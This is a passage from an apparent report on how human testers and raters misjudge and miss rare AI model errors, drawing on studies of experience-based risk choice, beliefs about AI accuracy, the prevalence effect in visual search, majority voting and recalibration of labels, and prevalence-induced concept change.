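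A second explanation is recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes too much weight. Rare events are usually absent from the last few draws, so recency would make people neglect them even after a long sample. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of each person's draws predicted 75% of choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. Later studies got conflicting results, probably because they ended sampling in different ways. Wulff and colleagues found recency when participants decided when to stop sampling, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People may stop soon after seeing an outcome that convinces them, which would make the last draws predict their choice even if they remembered every draw.

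Recency also fails to explain how people choose over many rounds. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, describes experiments in which a rare outcome affected choices most 11 to 16 rounds after it occurred, and least three rounds after. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* reports that models in which people recall a few past outcomes at random predict choices better than models that give recent outcomes more weight.

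The remaining possibility is that people give a rare event less weight even when they have seen it as often as its probability implies. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate this cause from the others, with 198 participants at the University of Nottingham. Each gamble was a deck of 40 cards in two colors, with a prize for each color. One group read the percentages and four groups drew cards, under conditions that differed by one feature at a time. Participants chose repeatedly between the gamble and different guaranteed sums, which let the researchers calculate how much weight each person gave to each probability.

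The table gives the median weights for a 2.5% chance (one winning card in 40) of winning £16. A weight of 2.5% would be accurate.

| What participants saw | Weight given to the 2.5% chance |
|---|---|
| Written percentages | 9.6% |
| All 40 cards, with a record on screen | 4.1% |
| The same, without knowing it was the whole deck | 4.8% |
| All 40 cards, with no record | 1.9% |
| 18 cards, winning color over-represented | 6.4% |
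| 18 cards, winning color under-represented | 1.2% |

In a simpler comparison of choices, people who drew cards favored rare events 9.35 percentage points less often than people who read the percentages. Under-representation of the rare color was the only cause that had a statistically significant effect by itself. When their samples were accurate, people who drew cards generally overweighted rare events, though often by less than people who read the percentages.

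With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The group that saw the whole deck without a record gave significantly less weight to small chances of winning than the group that read percentages, so poor memory, or people's distrust of their own memory, may also contribute. Other measurements of these weights conflict. Wulff and colleagues list 12 analyses that found underweighting of experienced rare events and 14 that found overweighting.

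Small samples are therefore the best-supported cause, and for very rare model behaviors they would be enough on their own. Participants in the 18-card groups were in much the same position as testers who read 50 outputs when the true rate is 1%. Each participant either saw the single winning card or did not, so it made up either 5.6% or 0% of their sample, while its true share was 2.5%.

### Reporting one rate and acting on another

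People can also overestimate a rare event's probability while acting as if it will not happen. In an experiment by Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam (2009), participants chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which is also an average loss of 3. Participants estimated the chance of the large loss at about 25%, which would make the gamble's average loss 5 points, yet they mostly chose it.

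Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated this in three experiments with 412 participants. Participants saw 120 rounds of outcomes, and from round 41 they also estimated the chance of the large loss in the next round. The researchers found the same contradiction in the averages, but it largely disappeared when they followed individuals from round to round. After a large loss, most people thought another was unlikely for a while, then grew more worried as rounds passed without one. They took the gamble when they felt safe and avoided it when they thought a loss was due. Losses seemed unlikely to them in most rounds, so they mostly gambled, but their high estimates in the other rounds pulled their average estimate above 15%.

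The outcomes were random, so these patterns did not exist. The participants' choices agreed with their beliefs at each moment, but their beliefs did not match the gamble. In the last two experiments, Szollosi and colleagues asked participants how many large losses they had seen. The average answers were between 14.6 and 15.5, and the true number was 18. Those answers correspond to a rate of 12% or 13%, much closer to the truth than the 25% in the earlier experiment. This suggests that a team should ask testers how many bad outputs they have seen, and out of how many, instead of asking how likely the next output is to be bad.

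Asking for an estimate may also contribute to the split. Erev and Plonsky, in *The J/DM Separation Paradox and the Reliance on the Small Samples Hypothesis* (2023), point out that a researcher who asks for a probability has to name the rare event, which makes people give it more weight. A rater answering a question about how often the model threatened users is reminded of threats, while a tester deciding whether to read another fifty transcripts gets no such reminder.

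Even knowing the correct rate may not keep people cautious. In an experiment Erev describes, people read that they could take a certain loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first, they chose the risky option about half the time. After five rounds of seeing the results, they chose it 65% of the time, although the written odds had not changed. Erev summarizes such behavior as acting on the belief that "it won't happen to me."

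This split matters when the same tester reports a rate and decides how much to check. Suppose reading an output takes one minute and an unnoticed case takes two hours to repair. Checking every output is worthwhile if the rate is above 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. A tester who reports a rate of 2% should therefore check everything, but may check very little after a long run of outputs without a case. A manager who reads the report may assume that the checking is as cautious as the reported rate, while one who sees only the light checking may assume that the tester considers the behavior negligible.

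The tester's choice also determines the next sample. At a true rate of 1%, cutting the weekly batch from 50 outputs to 20 raises the chance of a week without a case from about 60% to 82%. The additional weeks without a case then seem to justify the cut. Hertwig and Erev describe a similar pattern among Israeli drivers who had paid for a car radio with a detachable panel to deter thieves. Many stopped detaching the panel within a year because nothing much had happened.

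Better estimates would not necessarily make testers more careful. When Szollosi and colleagues paid people for accurate estimates as well as for good choices, the estimates fell toward the true 15%, but people took the gamble more often, with a clear increase in the largest experiment. In that task, the extra risk did not lower people's average payoff. A tester who corrects an exaggerated 2% to an accurate 1% might also check less, which would be a mistake in the example above because checking everything is worthwhile at either rate. It is safer for the team to decide how many outputs to check before anyone starts reading, and to change that number only in response to the pooled count.

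## What people believe about how often AI systems err

Questions about AI errors often have no correct answer, unlike questions about death statistics or gambles. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* reports a May 2025 survey in which researchers from Google and the Ad Council asked 1,503 US adults how often generative AI tools make mistakes. Of these adults, 70% said sometimes or more often, 18% said rarely, and 2% said never.

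Nobody can check these answers for accuracy, because generative AI tools in general have no single true error rate. Naser found that the share of citations that were invented ranged from zero to more than half, depending on the model and the request. Respondents who answered "rarely" and "often" could both be right if they were thinking of different tasks, such as spelling and bibliographies. They may also have meant different percentages by the same word. Only "never" is certainly wrong, and few people chose it for mistakes in general, but 11% said that the tools never get facts wrong.

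In the survey, people who used AI both at work and privately did not differ reliably from non-users in their odds of saying that mistakes happen often or very often (odds ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.37). Attitudes toward AI were much more strongly associated with this belief. People who were very or extremely concerned about AI had 4.55 times the odds of those who were not concerned, and people who found it very useful had about a quarter of the odds of those who did not find it useful.

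The researchers estimated each of these effects while holding the others constant, which may hide part of the effect of using AI. Using AI probably makes people more familiar with it, and people who called themselves very familiar had 2.64 times the odds of expecting frequent mistakes. Using AI may also convince people that it is useful, and those who think so tend to expect fewer mistakes. But users and non-users gave broadly similar answers even before any adjustment. Many people's opinions about the error rate seem to depend little on errors they have seen themselves.

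### Judging answers one at a time

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's beliefs about accuracy with the true rate by using questions with known answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its multiple-choice exam questions correctly, and Google's PaLM2 answered 50% correctly. A version of GPT-4o answered 63% of its trivia questions correctly.

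A set of such probabilities implies an error rate. Someone who gives 40 answers an average probability of 80% of being correct expects 8 of them to be wrong, but at GPT-3.5's accuracy about 18 would be wrong. Participants' probabilities were generally too high on the exam questions.

Participants could also barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

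The evidence that people overestimate AI systems' accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they cannot find the errors. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' internal confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, which made low-confidence answers more common than in the full set of exam questions. A participant who correctly believed that a model got 70% of ordinary exam questions right would therefore have overestimated its accuracy on a selected set where it got 55%.

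In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong. Participants were less confident when the explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure". A developer could therefore make a model seem more or less error-prone by changing its style, without changing its error rate. But participants' probability estimates were closer to the truth when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

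### From one answer to the next

Users see a model succeed or fail on a few tasks and have to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered question x′.

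Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them a model's response to another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change.

They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their beliefs. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom did not change their expectations about arithmetic.

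These inferences can be badly wrong. Llama-2, an older model from Meta, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a soccer word problem. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve another problem of the same kind, but it failed on one with almost identical wording.

Vafa and colleagues knew which questions each of eight models answered correctly, so they could compare people's predicted beliefs with the truth. They scored each belief as

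yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the belief that it will answer correctly, and α sets how much the wrong answers count. They then divided the average by the highest score possible. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight. When α was 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 had the worst. The researchers conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models.

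That conclusion rests on a very small difference. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means people would have given it about a 62% chance of being right on those questions. Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best score, 0.392, which corresponds to about 61%. People would have overestimated every model on the questions it got wrong, and by nearly the same amount.

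Other research suggests that people begin with a general opinion of AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own, and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it. This would fit Vafa and colleagues' results if people hold a general opinion and revise it only for questions that look related to the one they just saw.

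People's general opinion of AI systems comes partly from what they know about other people. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the average choices that GPT-4o would make for a user in a series of decision problems. Their predictions were much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. A rater who has never seen a model invent a source may likewise base an estimate on how often a colleague would do so, and guess far too low.

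### Errors on easy tasks

The same habit affects how people interpret a mistake. Suppose a rater thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would fail 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a weak one would fail 20% and 70%. The chance that the system is weak rises from 50% to 91% after one failure on an easy task, but only to 64% after one failure on a hard task. This reasoning is sound for students, but it misleads the rater if the tasks that are hard for the system differ from those that are hard for people.

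Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, used 414 school mathematics problems to test whether people expect AI to struggle with the problems that people find hard. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to difficulty. Yet for each 10-point increase in difficulty, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving the problem by about 3 percentage points, and their estimate of another person's chance by 6.5. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

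Experience did not fully correct these beliefs. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or the AI and saw each result. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything. Only 15% did so when the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", without a name or a typing effect.

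Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot called Dewey. All the answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might forgive advice on where to install one more readily than advice on baby food. The less understandable mistakes lowered people's beliefs about Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and 39% of the people who saw them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Dreyfuss and Raux report that parents found a large majority of Dewey's answers highly useful, but the participants saw only failures and could not estimate how often it failed.

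A later, preregistered experiment did not find the same effect on people's willingness to use AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on more diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, not a significant difference.

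The two results may differ because participants in the later experiment saw the error rate before they bid. Someone who knows the tool failed on three of ten diagrams has less need to infer its ability from the kind of mistake it made. If that is the reason, giving raters a count would protect them from overreacting to one stupid error. But participants' ratings of how helpful AI would be still fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams.

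The bids also responded weakly to the number of errors. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five, so a fivefold increase in errors reduced it by less than a quarter. A person who cared only about the average payoff would bid 50 cents times the chance of success. For such a person, these bids would imply chances of 54%, 48% and 42%, but the tool had succeeded on 90%, 70% and 50% of the diagrams. The bids can't be read as estimates of the tool's error rate, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have disliked risk.

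Ratings of quality can be even less sensitive to frequency. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), 33 people watched sequences of ten images taken near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI was supposed to highlight every person. They rated each sequence from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI found everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were relatively hard to see, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight.

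Müller placed the highlights by hand and so knew the exact number of misses, but a rating of quality cannot be compared with a count. The ratings also did not follow the count closely. The average rating was 68.9 for sequences with misses in two images, 55.5 for three images, and 57.8 for all ten.

The kind of miss affected ratings more than the number of misses. When the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks just ahead of the train, the average rating was 36.3, compared with 81.9 for a similar miss far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger and that its only job was to detect people.

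Participants also rated each image individually, and their overall ratings were lower than the average of their image ratings. For sequences with obvious misses, the image ratings averaged 69.0 and the overall rating was 53.9. A team that asks raters for an overall impression may therefore get a harsher rating than the same raters' item-by-item judgments would support.

### Complaints and counts

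Outside the laboratory, people often complain that a model has become worse, and occasionally someone can check whether they are right. In a poll on the website Android Authority, more than 60% of over 1,200 votes were cast for the view that Google's Gemini had declined in recent months (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). No measured error rate accompanied the poll, and dissatisfied readers had more reason to vote.

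The errors behind complaints about Anthropic's Claude in August and early September 2025 have been partly counted. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models. One bug sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, as InfoQ (2025) reported, 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

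These figures are consistent with each other. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, 30% of users would encounter the problem within about 45 requests, which a programmer can easily send in a day.

But the log counted requests that reached the wrong server, whether or not the user could tell. The complaints came from people who had noticed bad answers, some of which were probably ordinary mistakes unrelated to the bugs. The other two bugs affected different models on different dates. The figures therefore cannot show whether users exaggerated how often Claude was failing.

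Users were right that something had changed in Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the problems went unnoticed inside Anthropic for too long.

Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its products. One introduced a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. After such a break, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. At first, the company could not reproduce the complaints in its own use of the product or in its tests. Another change, an instruction to write shorter responses, had passed several weeks of testing but later lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set. That figure cannot be compared with the complaints either, because a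 3% drop on one test does not mean that 3% of users' requests had worse results.

In both cases, complaints revealed a problem that internal tests had missed. But companies have little reason to publish a detailed investigation when they find nothing wrong, so these two cases cannot show how often such complaints are justified.

### Rates below 1%

The experiments mostly involved common errors. The lowest error rate was 10% for the diagrams, 18% for the mathematics problems and 37% for the trivia questions. Only Anthropic's rate, 0.8%, is below 1%, and nobody asked those users to estimate it.

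The finding that people overestimate accuracy does not necessarily apply to very low error rates. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, people can overestimate its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, while someone who assumes a 1% error rate overestimates its errors tenfold. If people's estimates are compressed on the log-odds scale, the same person could underestimate how often a model fails difficult exam questions and overestimate how often it does something that happens once in a thousand responses.

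People probably also have difficulty recognizing wrong answers when errors are rare, at least if the errors look like good answers. Participants could barely find the errors when almost half the answers were wrong, and there is no obvious reason they would do better when one in a thousand is wrong. This applies to errors such as an invented source that looks genuine, but not to a threat.

The kind of error may matter more at low rates than it did in these experiments. A user who encounters a rare behavior will usually have seen it only once, and so must judge from that one case. Dreyfuss and Raux came closest to this situation, because their participants revised a belief after seeing one result. But those participants had not first seen the model succeed hundreds of times, as most users will have done before a rare failure. A long run of good answers might reduce the effect of a strange mistake,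 or make the mistake more striking and easier to remember.

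## Detecting and classifying rare cases

As real cases become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, even when the cases are no harder to spot. This is called the prevalence effect. Under other conditions, people instead start flagging items they would once have accepted. The main experiments on these two biases used X-rays, blood cells, colored dots and short research proposals rather than AI outputs, but the task was much like a rater's. Participants looked at one item at a time and made a yes-or-no decision about each.

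### Why rarity raises the bar

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a rater can tell cases from non-cases and how much evidence the rater requires before flagging one. For example, a rater looking for invented citations will find them more suspicious on average than genuine ones, but the two groups overlap because some genuine papers have odd titles and some invented ones look ordinary. Psychologists call the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, d′ ("d prime"). The rater flags every citation above some threshold of suspicion. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses but doesn't change d′.

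(Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Sensitivity in the medical sense used so far does depend on the threshold.)

Suppose a certain feature is ten times as common in invented citations as in genuine ones. If half of all citations are invented, a citation with that feature has a 91% chance of being invented. If one in a thousand is invented, the chance is only 1%. A rater who expects few cases therefore has good reason to demand stronger evidence.

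If the evidence follows a normal curve in both groups, with an average of 0 for non-cases and d′ for cases, then evidence of strength x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as common among cases as among non-cases. A rater makes the fewest errors by flagging an item when this ratio exceeds the odds against a case, (1 − p)/p, where p is the prevalence. Solving for x gives

threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

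The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second term is zero when half the items are cases and grows as cases become rarer. The table shows the results for a rater with a d′ of 3.

| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | Share of items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 50% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.12% | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 0.007% | 0.028% |

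This rater distinguishes cases from non-cases equally well in every row but misses most cases when they are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the rater flags items at less than a third of the true rate. The rater in the earlier worked example overstated the same rate elevenfold. A count of flags can therefore be far too low or far too high, depending on the rater's threshold.

The earlier rater made 1,009 errors in 100,000 responses. Someone who flagged nothing would have made only 100, so a team that scores raters on accuracy rewards them for missing rare cases. Safety teams usually consider a miss much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, the logarithm in the formula becomes ln((1 − p)/(kp)). At a prevalence of 0.1%, the threshold returns to the midpoint only when k is 999. Raters can't know where to put their threshold unless they are told how much worse a miss is.

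### Searching for rare targets

In the best-known demonstration, published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people without special training look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. False alarms also fell when tools were rarer, as expected if people were requiring stronger evidence before reporting a tool.

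Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, ran a similar search with students in Japan and reported enough data to compare them with an ideal rater. The students were told the prevalence before each block of trials and saw "Correct" or "Wrong" after each answer. The last column shows the ideal rater's misses, calculated with the formula above for someone with the same d′ who makes as few errors as possible.

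| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | Misses with the fewest total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 | 15% |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 | 28% |

Misses rose fivefold while sensitivity (d′) barely changed. The students missed only slightly more than the ideal rater, so most of their misses came from a sensible response to rarity rather than carelessness, and greater effort would do little to reduce them. When each student also did the task in front of two video cameras, knowing that someone would analyze the footage, misses at 2% prevalence fell by less than three percentage points.

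*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. On average, people's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, and d′ did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished. Most studies set low prevalence at 2% to 5%, and very few went below 1%.

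Professionals also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. In normal work, where three or four women in a thousand have cancer, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the share they missed in the later session.

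The rarest targets in the literature come from a phone game, Airport Scanner, whose players search simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs found in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted an item 92% of the time if it appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the time if it was one of the 30 items that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The common and rare items were different objects, so some of the gap may come from how easy each one was to recognize. The players were also not professional screeners.

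The game is relevant to AI testing because the rarity of each type of item affected how often players found it. Mitroff makes the same point about mammograms, where cancer may appear in one case in a hundred but a particular sign of it in far fewer. Likewise, a policy violation may appear in 1% of the outputs a rater sees and a threat against the user in 0.01%. A rater well practiced at catching violations in general could still miss the threat, particularly if it is veiled.

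Some misses happen because people stop searching too soon, not because the evidence is borderline. Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, which determines how long people search before giving up. Miyazaki's students were slower to answer "absent" than "present" when half the displays had a target, but faster when targets were rare. Someone checking long transcripts might similarly stop reading each one sooner after a long run of harmless ones, and so miss even an obvious case near the end of one.

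### When most raters miss the same case

Labeling teams often give each item to several people and take the majority answer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found that this can make misses more common. They reanalyzed two experiments in which 96 Vanderbilt University students judged whether photographed white blood cells were "blasts", which the instructions described as cancerous. The researchers told the students what share of the cells were blasts before each block, and gave feedback only during practice. When 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

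Let p now be the chance that one rater recognizes a real case, and suppose that three raters judge it independently. All three recognize it with probability p³. Exactly two recognize it with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three can be the person who misses it. A majority therefore recognizes the case with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose three raters judge a case independently and each detects it with probability p. The majority detects it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Subtracting this from p leaves p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is between 0 and 0.5. So majority voting increases misses if each rater is more likely than not to miss the case.

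For the students, p was 48.9%, so one person missed 51.1% of blasts. By the formula, a majority of three would miss 51.6% and a majority of seven would miss 52.4%. The increase is small because p was so close to one half. At the 79% miss rate in the last row of the first table, a majority of three would miss 89% of cases and a majority of seven would miss 96%.

The students' labels matched the formula's predictions. Epping and colleagues drew one, three, five or seven judgments per image at random and took the majority. Misses rose with the number of judgments when 10% of the cells were blasts, but fell when 25% or 50% were. When 90% were blasts, false alarms rose with the number of judgments, for the same reason.

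The formula assumes that every case is equally difficult, but real cases vary. Suppose 90% of raters recognize each case in the plainer half, and only 30% recognize each case in the subtler half. A single rater would miss 40% of all cases on average. A majority vote of seven raters would catch nearly all the plain cases but miss 87% of the subtle ones, or 44% overall. Voting can therefore increase misses even when the average miss rate for a single rater is below 50%. The cases lost through voting are the subtle ones, which a safety team is least likely to find some other way.

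A team can also change the voting rule so that one flag out of three is enough to mark an item. Three independent raters who each miss 51.1% of cases would then together miss 13%. False alarms would nearly triple, so the rule suits teams that can check every flagged item a second time. The raters would together miss more than 13% if they tend to miss the same cases.

### Changing the feedback and the answer format

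Epping and colleagues then tested remedies on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. A third of the images were gold-standard items, which had known answers, and participants received feedback and scores only on those. The other two thirds needed labels, and 20% of them were blasts in every condition. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups, and 290 people took part.

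In half of the groups, 20% of the gold-standard items were blasts, as in the unlabeled images, and in the other half 50% were. Within each half, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast, with a scoring rule that rewarded accurate probabilities.

Participants who saw 50% blasts among the gold-standard items missed fewer blasts in the unlabeled images and raised more false alarms, which brought the two kinds of error much closer to equal. The unlabeled images had not changed, so the participants seem to have learned from the feedback how common blasts were and set their thresholds accordingly.

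Asking for probabilities did not help much with one person's answers, but it did when the researchers combined answers from nine people. With 20% blasts in the feedback, a majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while the average of nine probabilities missed far fewer. Someone who sees a 45% chance of a blast would probably vote "no", which hides their suspicion, but the 45% still counts in an average.

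The researchers next tried to correct the probabilities with the equation

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

This correction has the same form as the equation for log-odds compression, but it is used to undo distortion. The researchers chose α and β to make the answers on gold-standard items match the truth, first for each person separately and then for the averages of nine people. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the approximate results were as follows.

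| Label | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, not recalibrated | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated individually | 58% | 3% |
| Average of nine recalibrated people | 55% | under 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated as a crowd | 9% | 3% |

Individual recalibration made misses much more common because making an answer more accurate can push it below 50%, which the researchers counted as "not a blast". Suppose a participant says 55% for cells that look ambiguous, and 35% of those cells are blasts. Recalibration correctly lowers the answer to 35%, but every blast in that group then becomes a miss. Epping and colleagues add that the correction can be unstable when each person has seen only a modest number of gold-standard items. Someone who completed the minimum of 200 trials would have seen about 13 blasts with known answers.

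Averaging then created another problem, which crowd recalibration could fix. If three people each say 35% when 20% of all cells are blasts, each has seen something that makes a blast more likely than usual. If they noticed different things, their combined evidence would justify a probability of about 71%, but their average is still 35%. In one of the sets of labels that the researchers plotted, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. Crowd recalibration moved many of these averages above 50%, turning misses into correct labels while adding few false alarms. It also worked better with more people per image.

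A nearly correct overall rate can hide these differences. With miss and false-alarm rates in the middle of their ranges, single participants would have labeled about 22% of the cells as blasts, close to the true 20%, but almost half of those labels would have been wrong. The recalibrated crowd would have labeled about 21% as blasts, with about one in eight of those labels wrong. Either set of labels might be good enough for estimating the rate, but not for training a model or studying the cases.

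Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on held-out images. The networks reproduced most of the pattern in the labels. Those trained on yes-or-no majorities with 20% blasts in the feedback missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. Networks trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest blasts in that condition. However, every network's probabilities were less accurate than those in its training labels, so a developer would need to recalibrate the network as well.

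Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance with gold-standard items that match the real prevalence, and using a separate set with more real cases for feedback. They caution that the biases may differ in strength and form in other fields, including content moderation, and they had no data on prevalence below 10%. A gold-standard set with a natural prevalence of 0.1% would need about 116,000 items to contain as many real cases as theirs did.

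Other attempts to use known cases have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and that these also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets through a search reduced misses, but mainly for the same kind of target. If that holds for AI outputs, planting obvious insults in a stream would do little to help a rater notice a subtle threat. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not catch more targets than having two people screen every image.

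### When the definition widens

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50% for half the students and fell to 6% for the others after the first few hundred dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This shift was in the middle of the range, and their answers about the clearest dots hardly changed. Levari and colleagues call this widening of a category prevalence-induced concept change.

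The students never received feedback, and the question had no correct answer for a dot halfway between purple and blue. Four more experiments with dots tested how easily the effect could be removed.

| Change to the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Told students that blue dots would definitely become less common | Category still widened |
| Asked students to answer the same way if a dot came up again | Category still widened |
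| Made the same request and offered $10 to the five most consistent students | Category still widened, but less |
| Cut the share of blue dots suddenly instead of gradually | Category widened about as much |
| Raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50% | Category narrowed |

By the researchers' statistical measure, the effect was about 30% smaller with the bonus than without any special instructions, although a prize for only five people out of a large group is a weak incentive. Asking for consistency without paying for it seems to have made the effect somewhat larger, which is discouraging for teams that rely on a reminder to apply the policy consistently.

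The effect also appeared with more complicated categories. Students judged 800 computer-generated faces, and when menacing faces became rare, they began to see milder ones as threats. In the experiment most like harm labeling, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for studies on human volunteers, each a sentence or two long. The researchers had used ratings from an earlier group of 356 people to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would make them itch.

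The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for half the students and fell to about 4% for the others. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the second group rejected more of the ambiguous ones, but the first group did not.

These students had no written rules about what made a proposal unethical, while people who label harmful outputs usually have a policy to follow. Raters have less room to widen a category when the policy defines it by observable features, such as whether the response gives a quantity for an ingredient. If they have to decide whether a response is "disrespectful", they have little more guidance than the students did.

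### What raters learn from feedback

When cases become rare, some people miss real ones and others flag milder ones. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback determines which of these happens. They showed 60 people recruited online the same kind of blue and purple dots, with the share of blue dots dropping from 50% to 10%. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without feedback. When blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more dots blue if they weren't.

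Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people monitor. Without feedback, people can notice only their own answers. If they keep answering "not blue", they may suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. With feedback, they can see their mistakes. Because most items are now non-cases, a growing share of those mistakes are false alarms, and people become stricter to avoid them.

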